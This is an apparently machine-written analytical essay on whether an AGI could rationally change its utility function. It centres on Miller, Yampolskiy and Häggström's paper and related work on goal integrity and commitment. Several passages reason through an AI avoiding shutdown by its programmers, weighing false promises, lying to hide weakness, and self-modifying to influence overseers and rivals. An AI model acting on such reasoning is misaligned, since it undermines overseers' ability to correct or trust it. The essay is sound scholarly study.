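# Could an AGI Rationally Change Its Utility Function? The Argument of Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström

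## Why an AGI is expected to keep its goals, and what the paper disputes

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across all relevant kinds of thinking. Theorists usually assume that an AGI would keep its ultimate goals, since giving up a goal normally makes it less likely to be achieved. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argued that this assumption can fail. An AGI among other capable agents may serve its present goal better by visibly replacing it with another. A more intelligent AGI would presumably spot more of these opportunities, so an AGI's goals could come to depend on its intelligence.

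James D. Miller is an economist, Roman Yampolskiy a computer scientist and Olle Häggström a mathematician. Their preprint is dated 28 January 2020. On 1 December 2020, Häggström announced in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020) that the journal *Philosophies* had published the finished article. By then they had added the word "strong" before "orthogonality thesis" in the title, which considerably narrows the claim they dispute. They had also added a final sentence to the abstract denying that the analysis weakens any argument about the risks of AGI. Without it, readers could easily and wrongly conclude that machines which adapt their goals to their neighbours must turn out friendly.

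### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer, a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. Making paperclips is its final goal, which it values for its own sake. It will also have instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it make paperclips. For example, it has reason to become smarter so that it can design better factories, and to keep running because it can't make paperclips if it stops.

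Economists describe what an agent values with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve the agent's final goal. The paperclip maximizer's score depends only on the number of paperclips and rises with it. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score. Most economic models assume that the utility function is set from outside and that the agent cannot change it. This is a tolerable simplification for humans, but a machine that can edit its own code might also be able to edit its utility function.

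Changing a utility function differs from changing a policy, which is an agent's plan for what to do in each situation. Suppose the paperclip maximizer builds a school because the mayor will otherwise cut off its electricity. It has adopted a new policy, but it still values only paperclips, and it will stop building schools once the mayor loses control of the power supply. If it had rewritten its utility function to value schools for their own sake, it would keep building them. Miller and his co-authors are concerned with changes to the utility function itself.

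### The argument for goal integrity

Suppose the paperclip maximizer considers becoming a thumbtack maximizer. It has not changed yet, so it can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips it predicts each would produce. Say it would make a million paperclips if it kept its goal, and a million thumbtacks but no paperclips if it switched. It would keep its goal, because its present utility function gives thumbtacks no value.

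This reasoning applies to almost any final goal, not just making paperclips. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if its future self still pursues it, so it has an instrumental reason to keep that goal unchanged. Miller and his co-authors call this goal integrity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called it goal-content integrity, and in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he considered it in a sense more basic than survival, because a software agent that can copy itself or move between machines has little reason to mind losing one body or copy if something carries on with the same final goal. He restricted the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns more.

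Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with a human example. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Telling him that his later self will be content with the new desire would not persuade him, since he is not trying to make his later self content.

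Recent experiments on language models are slightly relevant here. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that larger models were less inclined to accept substantial changes to their future values, but cautioned that this does not show current models actively resisting such changes. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to identify with different things. In hypothetical multiple-choice scenarios, models trained to identify with their goal rejected a maintainer's proposal to replace it 8 percentage points more often than untrained models did, and models trained to identify with their preferences rejected the replacement of those preferences 24 points more often. Both studies concern changes imposed by someone else, whereas the 2020 argument concerns changes the agent chooses. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came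 somewhat closer by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in what the models wrote, even in a run of more than a hundred rounds. However, the experiment did not offer the models better treatment in return for changing.

### The exceptions that were there from the start

The argument for goal integrity rests on the easily missed premise that a goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. If so, replacing the goal can only make those actions serve the original goal less well. But an actual machine's utility function is also a physical thing that takes up memory and that other agents may be able to read.

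The people who developed the theory knew this. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification, and his abstract already set aside some exceptional systems that would want to modify theirs. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, describes three such cases, all of which arise because the machine represents its utility function physically:

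- The utility function may refer to itself. An agent that scores the future by how long its stored utility function has the value zero does best by changing what it has stored. Omohundro thought this a very obscure design.
- Storage may be expensive. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. He thought this unlikely to matter much either.
- The agent may want to deter an enemy. It can add a term that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retribution is costly, and then reveal the new function to the other side.

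Omohundro credited the case of deterrence to the researcher Carl Shulman and found it the most interesting. The aim is to make a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others believe because the agent will have reason to carry it out. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no reason to waste steel on revenge once the damage is done, and an attacker who knows this need not fear it. An agent that values revenge does have a reason to retaliate. Miller and his co-authors developed their 2020 paper from this idea, and they quote Omohundro's written version at length. There he added that the opponent must actually believe what the agent reveals, which brings its own complications.

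Bostrom's list has four entries. Two, storage costs and preferences about one's own goals, match Omohundro's. As an example of the latter, Bostrom imagined an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. The other two are social. Under "social signaling", he described an agent that misses good deals because potential partners cannot trust it, and so might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Under "social preferences", he noted that other agents may care what goals an agent has, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them.

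In a footnote, Bostrom considered an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic final goal towards them, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. Bostrom said it could get an equivalent result without changing its goal, by always choosing to act as if it had the altruistic one. That reply is weaker where other agents can inspect its goal and decide how to treat it based on what they find.

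Omohundro called his exceptions "odd cases". Miller and his co-authors think the game-theoretic one is not odd for a machine that has to cooperate, bargain, promise, threaten or resist blackmail. Bostrom had partly allowed for this, writing that strategic considerations complicate the instrumental reasons of a superintelligence that cannot rule out powerful rivals, and that nobody yet fully understood how. The 2020 paper adds scenarios in which changing a goal serves the old goal, and the claim that such changes would vary with intelligence.

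### Two readings of the orthogonality thesis

That further claim conflicts with the other half of the theory, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence could exist that only wants to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he took no stand on whether some goals are irrational in a richer sense. The thesis does not imply that all possible agents would be equally easy to build, and he expected a machine with a simple goal to be easier to create than one with human-like values.

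Miller and colleagues find an ambiguity in the words "freely vary", and they resolve it by asking where the environment comes in:

- **Strong orthogonality thesis:** in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- **Weak orthogonality thesis:** for more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment in which they are compatible.

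The order of the words "any" and "some" determines what would refute each thesis. One kind of environment in which a large class of pairs is unstable would be enough to refute the strong thesis, whereas refuting the weak thesis would require a large class of pairs that are unstable in every environment. A single exceptional pair would refute neither. Bostrom pointed out that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long, and the phrase "more or less" allows for such exceptions. Miller and colleagues direct their scenarios only against the strong thesis.

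Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström acknowledge that an AGI that rewrites its goal could equally well serve as a counterexample to goal integrity. They present it as a violation of orthogonality because, in most of their examples, whether the AGI decides to change its goal depends on how intelligent it is.

The word "strong" has another use in this literature, which can cause confusion. Arbital distinguishes weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is the claim that for any achievable goal, such as making paperclips, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing the goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it for a large payment. This is a claim about the design of minds and doesn't cover an agent's environment or neighbours, so one could accept it in full and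 still agree that a paperclip maximizer surrounded by rivals would do well to change its goal.

### Three environments and a story

Miller and colleagues argue that how far an AGI should change its goals depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent has no need to care how others treat it, and so has no reason of this kind to change. (The preprint says that the "full" orthogonality thesis applies here, and the journal version says the "weak" one does. Strictly speaking, this environment is an example that makes the weak thesis true.) An AGI that faces a few agents powerful enough to help or hurt it will probably make some modifications, and which ones will depend on its intelligence. In a hyper-competitive environment, many equally equipped AGIs fail to coordinate, and any that falls slightly behind dies. An AGI there would give up almost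 its entire original utility function for one that helps it survive, in large part by influencing how its peers behave. The preprint states this without qualification, while the journal version adds that it holds "under certain plausible conditions".

The paper opens with a story that runs through all of these situations, as an illustration that assumes the AGI's calculations favour the change at each step. A paperclip maximizer reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers may turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, because it expects this to produce more paperclips. Later it adds the rest of humanity, giving each of the three concerns a third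 of the weight. It makes its code easier to read, to calm the fear that it is only pretending to be friendly until it is strong enough to stop, and it gives itself an enormous aversion to yielding to blackmail. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn every human being into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. Goal integrity now protects the new goal, so the AGI searches its own system for any hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have planted to switch it back. It spreads to other galaxies, meets a few alien intelligences that form and betray coalitions, and finally meets thousands of peers that compete for the same resources. Each can gain a slight edge by trading away a little more of what it originally cared about, and the survivors end up with almost the same utility function. Paperclips have only a small percentage of the weight in that function, although in the journal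 version the resources behind that percentage would still have been enough to give trillions of people long and happy lives.

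## When changing a goal serves the goal it replaces

The paperclip maximizer in the opening story rewrites its goal because it expects the change to produce more paperclips. Miller and his co-authors generalize this into the rule that a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to yield more utility as measured by its current function. They add that two conditions will usually have to hold for a change to pass this test. The AGI must care how other agents treat it, and its utility function must be at least partly observable, so that others can respond to the change.

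Suppose an AGI would make 1,000,000 paperclips if its programmers left it running, but there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off because they can see that it cares only about paperclips. Keeping its goal gives it an expected 100,000 paperclips. If it gave half the weight in its utility function to the programmers' desires, it would make only 600,000, but the chance of a shutdown would fall to 5%. That comes to an expected 570,000 paperclips, so it should change its goal. But if the programmers could not read its utility function, the change would not lower the chance of a shutdown. Changing would then give it an expected 60,000 paperclips, so it should keep its goal. It should also keep its goal if it were too powerful for anyone to switch off, since changing would reduce its output from 1,000,000 to 600,000.

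In the published referee reports on *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, the first referee found the logic of the three conditions unclear. One condition, that the change score better, already holds in exactly the right cases. The other two are not sufficient even together, because the AGI's goals must also differ from what the other agents want. Programmers who also wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to switch off a paperclip maximizer. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström replied that the better score is necessary and sufficient, and that it will probably occur only where the other two conditions hold.

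Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström allow for an AGI that changes its utility function simply because it values doing so, which would not require other agents. They do not count an AGI as changing its utility function if it wants one thing if some mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Such an AGI will start behaving differently when it settles the conjecture, but its utility function covered both possibilities all along.

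### Why not change the behaviour and keep the goal?

The second referee raised a harder problem. Let π be the best policy according to the original utility function U, and π' the best policy according to the new function U'. If the change makes the AGI better off by U, then π' must score higher by U than π does. But by definition, π already scores highest by U. And if π' is better, why doesn't the AGI follow π' and keep U? The referee suspected that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström had confused utility functions with policies. The referee also asked why, in the opening story, the programmers' desires had to enter the AGI's final goal, when helping the programmers could have remained an instrumental goal.

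The authors answered that rewriting U can be part of the best policy. They imagine a villain who holds a gun to your head and has a neuroscanner that shows your utility function. Unless you change it, the villain will shoot you and then destroy everything you value. Behaving differently will not help while the scanner still shows U.

The referee assumes that the outcome depends only on what the AGI does. Suppose that it also depends on what others find when they inspect the AGI. Let V(b, g) be the expected score by U when the AGI's behaviour is b and the goal they find is g. If g makes no difference, the AGI can't gain by changing it, and the referee is right. If others respond to g, then V(b, U') can be higher than V(b, U) for the same behaviour b. In the example with the programmers, an AGI that behaved as if it cared about them but left its code alone would still face a 90% chance of a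 shutdown. It would expect 60,000 paperclips, compared with 570,000 if it really changed.

The second referee accepted the case of the villain but doubted that one could claim "any generality from this". The referee suggested that the programmers' reading of the AGI's code plays the same part in the opening story as the neuroscanner, and wondered how reliable such readings could be. This seems the right question to raise. If others can see only behaviour, an AGI can get the same treatment by behaving well for as long as that serves its goals. Its utility function becomes important when others expect that good behaviour will one day stop serving those goals. The programmers in the story expect this, so an instrumental goal of helping them would not have been enough.

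The referee also pointed out that if an AGI can rewrite its utility function overnight, seeing the function today may be little help in predicting what it will be tomorrow. Miller and his co-authors concede that this makes prediction harder, but they think others could still partly predict the changes, because the AGI would make them to influence others. This helps somewhat, but a partner may not be reassured by being able to predict that the AGI will change again.

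A year later, Häggström (2021) gave a cleaner version of the villain scenario in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon had argued that a superintelligence capable of ethical reasoning would see that killing everybody for the sake of paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal. Häggström doubted that ethical reflection would have this effect on a paperclip maximizer, but thought that an ultimatum could. In his scenario, a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the maximizer. The captor can read the maximizer's source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain.

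The maximizer is choosing between essentially no paperclips and 10¹⁷ of them, so it obeys. It does not need much trust in the captor, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that the captor keeps its word is worth an expected 100 million paperclips. The captor can read the maximizer's code, so pretending to obey would be useless.

The example shows that changing a goal can serve the old goal, at least under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical theories for which Häggström says it works. It does not show that such situations are common. It depends on a captor that has overwhelming power, can read everything and says exactly which goal it wants to see. Häggström concluded that superintelligent agents would rarely or never revise their final goals outside special game-theoretic situations. In the 2020 paper, he and his co-authors had written of "a vast number of situations"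 in which an AGI would benefit from doing so. Both statements could be true if powerful agents are often in such special situations, but nobody has estimated how often that would be.

### Wireheading and the agents that keep their goals

Miller and his co-authors accept that wireheading is a real concern, but they do not count it as a case of an AGI changing its final goal to something easier. In the standard example, an AGI that is supposed to promote X has an internal meter recording its progress. It discovers that it can raise the reading by tampering with the meter, and stops promoting X. An AGI that valued X would judge the tampering by its effect on X and would see no benefit. If the AGI tampers anyway, we were wrong about its goal, which was a high meter reading from the beginning.

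Häggström had used the same kind of reply when the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't work out that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. If it switched for that reason, Häggström answered, its goal had really been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Using this reply too often could make goal integrity true by definition, because any agent that dropped its goal would turn out never to have had it.

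Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, avoided the problem by specifying how an agent values its future and then proving what it would do. In their model the agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the utility function it will have next. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, multiplying them by a further factor γ (less than 1) for each step into the future. They compared three kinds of agent:

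- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It does best by adopting a function that always returns 1, which gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 this is 10, whatever happens in the world.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current function, but overlooks the effect that modifying itself will have on its later actions. It is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may wreck itself by accident.
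- A realistic agent scores the future by its current function and correctly predicts that a modified self would act differently. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it goes on to choose will also be optimal by its original function.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic agent would leave its utility function alone because it would see that its future self would no longer try to win at chess. They reserve the word "wireheading" for tampering with the evidence or reward that comes in from outside, so using the bug would not count. Their theorem does not rule out wireheading in this sense, and a realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins.

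So the argument for goal integrity holds for agents that foresee the effects of modifying themselves and judge the future by their current utility function. But the proof also assumes that what the environment does next cannot depend on the agent's self-modifications, which Everitt and colleagues describe as a mainly technical assumption. It excludes the neuroscanner, the programmers who read code and Häggström's captor. Under this assumption, g makes no difference to V(b, g), and the second referee's objection is correct. Without it, a realistic agent would obey the captor because it judges the future by its current function and cares about paperclips.

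Another way around the theorem involves no other agents. The model lets the agent combine any action with any utility function, so it can always act as it likes and keep its goal. In reality, an action may also change the agent's goal. In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent with two buttons whose only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. Given ten presses, she will alternate and press the left button five times. If she insisted on keeping her goal, she would never press it at all. Gallow treats such cases as exceptions. He finds that if we know nothing about an agent's desires and treat them as a random draw, rationality biases her towards keeping them but doesn't guarantee that she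 will.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that an agent makes a mistake if it abandons its goal for nothing. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal integrity relies only on means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal, they argue, is not failing to take a required means to any goal it has, because by the time the old goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it. They don't predict that AIs will drop their goals, only that doing so would not be instrumentally irrational, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

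The argument draws on an unsettled question in philosophy. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, gives the usual principle that if, at some time, you intend an end and believe a certain means is necessary for it, you ought to intend that means. On one common reading, the principle only prohibits a combination of attitudes, so you can comply by either intending the means or giving up the end. Ferrero observes that the standard examples all concern attitudes a person has at the same time, and that it is much less obvious whether rationality also constrains how attitudes at one time relate to attitudes at another.

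One critic replied with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. According to the timing argument, she is never irrational, because on the first day she works towards her goal and on the second day she no longer has it. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one without pressing it.

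Southan and colleagues anticipated this, and call it the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack the means you need later, as Marian would if she poured away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because then she will never fail to achieve a goal she still has. The critic responds that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, rather than in failing to achieve the goal. This seems right, because somebody who pours away the paint and then happens to find another tin in the garage has still acted irrationally, even though the wall gets painted.

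The reply is stronger still for the kind of agent in the 2020 paper, which ranks its options by their expected score on its present utility function. If Marian doesn't press the button, the wall will stay unpainted, and her first-day function gives that a low score. Whether she keeps that function on the second day matters only because it helps her predict whether the wall will be blue. Abandoning the goal would look harmless only if she scored the second day by whatever goals she has then. That would make her close to the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, except that the hedonistic agent gains by changing its goal, while Southan and colleagues say only that an agent who abandons a goal loses nothing. Their argument has more force if a goal is only a current intention, with no standing preference about how the future goes.

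The timing argument challenges the "only if" in the rule proposed by Miller and his co-authors. It does not affect the "if", because a paperclip maximizer that defied Häggström's captor would be refusing the best means to a goal it still had. But if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an AGI could also give up paperclips for no benefit and remain rational. Although this would give AGIs more freedom to change their goals, it would undermine the 2020 paper's predictions, which depend on AGIs changing their goals when there is something to gain and otherwise keeping them. The paper's link between goals and intelligence depends on this too. The safest reading is that the "only if" describes agents that judge the future by their current utility function, and that whether an actual machine does so depends on how people build and train it.

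### A second change of goal

An agent that follows the rule faithfully can still fare badly if it changes its goal more than once, because each change alters the standard for judging the next. Miller and his co-authors imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To establish trust, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its utility function.

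Suppose fighting would leave the world with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, and joining the third AGI would leave it with no paperclips and 40 thumbtacks.

| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the half-and-half function | Score by the original paperclip function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Join | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The former paperclip maximizer now has the half-and-half function, so it joins. It agreed to two changes that were each an improvement by the function it had at the time, yet it ends up working to rid the universe of paperclips. The first referee thought this an excellent point. The authors admit that their proposed remedy goes somewhat against their opening story, in which the AGI gradually gives up most of its concern for paperclips.

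The AGI can prevent this by adding a safeguard to its first change. When it gives thumbtacks half weight, it also gives itself a large penalty for ever accepting a further change that would leave it worse off under the original paperclip function. With a penalty of 100, joining the third AGI would score 20 − 100 = −80 and fighting would score 10, so it would fight. If it repeats this precaution every time it changes, it will accept only changes that raise its expected score under every utility function it has ever had.

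This safeguard may provide more protection than a paperclip maximizer wants. Once the AGI adopts a third function, the safeguard also protects the half-and-half one, so the AGI might have to refuse a change that would increase paperclips but reduce thumbtacks too much. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström therefore suggest that the original AGI might also restrict its future self's desire to add safeguards of its own.

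But a partner would want those additional safeguards, and the more firmly the AGI protects its original goal, the less trust it gains by changing it. A thumbtack maximizer has little reason to trust that a paperclip maximizer will keep valuing thumbtacks if its new utility function is easy to change again. The basic safeguard could also put a partner off. In the example, the thumbtack maximizer would get 40 thumbtacks rather than 10 by joining the third AGI, but its safeguarded ally would insist on a war for the sake of 10 paperclips. A thumbtack maximizer that could read the safeguard would foresee this before agreeing to the alliance.

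## Promises, secrets, bargains and threats

Miller and his co-authors take most of their cases for changing a utility function from game theory. They describe these cases mainly in words, so most of the numbers below are illustrative. Every payoff to the AGI measures how well it does by its original utility function.

### Promises

Suppose an AGI gets 10 units of utility if Alice plays Nice and 0 if she plays Mean. Alice moves first, and the AGI promises to reward her afterwards for playing Nice. Giving the reward would lower the AGI's utility by 4, and Alice wants it enough to play Nice if she expects to get it. But once she has played Nice, the AGI would only lose by rewarding her, so it would break its promise. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, and the AGI gets 0. If the AGI had visibly given itself a penalty of more than 4 for breaking promises, it would keep its promise, Alice would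 play Nice, and the AGI would end up with 6.

Threats have the same problem, as in Omohundro's case of deterrence. Suppose punishing Alice for playing Mean would lower the AGI's utility by 3. The AGI could make its threat credible by adding to its utility function a penalty of more than 3 for failing to carry out threats. If Alice then plays Nice, the AGI keeps the whole 10 because it doesn't have to punish her. If she hasn't noticed the change and plays Mean, the AGI punishes her and ends up with −3.

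The idea is older than the literature on AGI. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. He observed that a blush may give away a lie, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need trust. His model explains tastes by their ability to bind people to actions that will later seem unattractive. For the AGI, the penalty works like a conscience, and readable code, like a blush, gives others a reason to trust it.

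Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard puzzle in decision theory, poses much the same problem. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), she has $1,000 and values the danger of being left behind at minus $1,000,000. She would gladly pay for the ride, but she knows that once she is in town she will see no reason to pay. The driver knows this too, so he leaves her in the desert.

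An agent that expects to play many such games might keep its promises to protect its reputation. Miller and his co-authors accept that this reduces the need to change a utility function, but they think the gain from cheating will sometimes outweigh the harm to the agent's reputation. They also point out that the ability to change weakens reputation, because an AGI that had cheated Alice could later rewrite itself to win back people's trust, and so would have less to lose by cheating her. They think other agents would also become suspicious of an AGI that could make itself honest and chose not to. They compare such an AGI to a person who could cast a truth spell on himself before a first date and doesn't. An AGI that others would otherwise have trusted might therefore have to change to keep that trust.

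### Keeping a secret

Honesty can also harm an AGI. In another of the paper's examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids the surrounding fields. Suppose the AGI loses 100 if the attacker destroys the castle and 20 if he raids the fields.

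If everyone knows that the AGI lies, the attacker learns nothing from what it says about the castle. The attacker always raids, and the AGI loses 20. An AGI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is. Its silence then reveals a weak castle, so the AGI loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average. Economists call this unraveling. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström conclude that an AGI would probably not want to make itself honest in every situation.

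A reader of Häggström's blog suggested that the AGI could get round this by using a random device to decide whether to stay silent when the castle is strong. Suppose the attacker destroys the castle only if it thinks the chance that the castle is weak is more than 80%. If the AGI stays silent in a quarter of the strong cases, then out of every 100 castles it will be silent for 50 weak ones and an average of 12.5 strong ones. When the AGI is silent, the castle is weak exactly 80% of the time, so the attacker only raids it. The AGI loses 20 in 62.5% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average loss of 12.5.

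So an honest AGI can do better than a known liar, and the example gives it no reason to remain one. It could match the liar's 20 by committing never to discuss the castle. It needs a commitment because, when the castle is strong and the device calls for silence, speaking would reduce its loss by 20. The reader described the device as publicly observable, but the attacker must be able to check only its odds, not each result. If the attacker also saw the results, silence would reveal a weak castle whenever the device had told the AGI to speak if the castle was strong, and the average loss would rise to 42.5. The AGI could still make this commitment by changing its utility function, but it would need to add an aversion to breaking its own rule about when to speak.

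### Splitting $100

Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. An AGI that visibly gives itself an enormous aversion to receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other agent would rather have $20 than nothing. But if both agents have this aversion, both get nothing.

Suppose agents meet at random, a share *h* of them are hard bargainers of this kind, and flexible agents split evenly with each other. A hard bargainer gets $80 from each flexible agent and nothing from another hard bargainer, for an average of 80(1 − *h*). A flexible agent averages 20*h* + 50(1 − *h*). The two averages are equal when *h* is 0.6. Becoming hard pays better below that share and staying flexible pays better above it, so the mix is stable. Everyone then averages $32, and 36% of meetings end with nothing for either side. If nobody could harden their preferences,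 everyone would get $50.

Each agent that becomes hard before the share of hard agents reaches 60% does better by its original utility function, even though the agents as a group do worse. The best change for an AGI therefore depends on which agents it will meet and how they have already modified themselves. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström say we should be very uncertain about how an AGI would modify itself for negotiations.

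Agents that can read each other could do better by splitting evenly with anyone who does the same and rejecting anyone who demands more. A hard bargainer who met only such agents would get nothing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) gives some evidence that conditional rules like this do well. It reports a tournament between nine strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player either shared a sum equally or took it all, and a language model read both players' strategies to work out which choice that player's strategy implied. The winning strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. However, the payoffs favoured cooperation, since a player gained about as much from receiving one share as it lost by giving five. No player could hold out for $80, so the result is only weak evidence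 about hard bargaining.

### Blackmail

Blackmail works when the victim believes that the blackmailer will do harm if the victim refuses to pay, and won't if the victim pays. An AGI could become a better blackmailer by visibly committing itself to both. It could also make itself harder to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 and threatens to do damage worth 50. An AGI that believes the threat will pay. If it had given itself a penalty of more than 40 for giving in, it would refuse, and a blackmailer who knew this would gain nothing by threatening it.

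Some blackmailers may not notice the change, or may carry out the threat anyway to frighten other victims. An AGI that refuses loses less on average than one that always has to pay 10, as long as its chance of suffering the damage is below 20%.

Deciding what the AGI should refuse is harder. Miller and his co-authors observe that the bargainer who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The AGI might also want to keep the option of bribing some of its enemies. It will lose useful deals if it defines blackmail too broadly, but blackmailers will rephrase their demands to get around a definition that is too narrow.

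Pascal's mugging is an extreme form of blackmail in which the threat is almost certainly empty, but the threatened harm is so large that giving in still has the higher expected utility. An AGI could protect itself by ceasing to care about such improbable harms, or by coming to value revenge on anyone who makes such a threat.

### Green paperclips and surrogate goals

In the paper's strangest proposal, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet agents that will want to harm it, so it visibly changes its utility function to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one counts as a paperclip under its original function.

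Tobias Baumann had proposed something similar for threats in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). He imagined an agent that cares about survival and adds a pointless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. The agent may still hand over money, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the sphere does no harm. Baumann also considered choosing a threatened outcome that would be good under the original goal, which is very close to the green paperclips, but he thought this version was particularly brittle.

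Both proposals have to work even after the agent starts acting on its new preferences. An AGI that hates green paperclips will spend resources preventing and destroying them, and those resources are wasted by the standard of its original utility function. Baumann suggested a goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat, although this requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary trade. The changed agent may also want to protect itself by dropping the surrogate goal or by adding a second one to shield the first. To prevent this, Baumann suggested that the agent could value keeping its new utility function as an end in itself.

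An enemy who knew why the AGI had changed would still make green paperclips if it simply wanted to frustrate whatever the AGI values now, because the AGI really does hate them. An enemy that wants fewer paperclips would not, and neither would one that wants to discourage other agents from trying the same trick. Baumann worried about this kind of retaliation, in which a threatener could attack the original goal to punish any change that makes threats less profitable. He therefore wanted a surrogate goal to leave the threatener's prospects as they were. The green-paperclip plan has no such protection, so it works only against enemies who target the AGI's current preferences.

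Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give surrogate goals to language models of 2023 and 2024. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens either to do real harm or to burn an equal amount of their own money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn money instead. They wanted the models to give in to both threats equally often. Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects in other situations.

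The experiment did not test whether threateners would believe that the surrogate goal was real. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if an agent cares equally about both outcomes, the threatener is indifferent between them and might still threaten the original goal. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. In the three-step procedure, the model that decides whether to give in need not be given any information about the surrogate goal. The procedure changes how the whole system responds to threats without giving that model a new goal.

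### Could a different decision theory do the same work?

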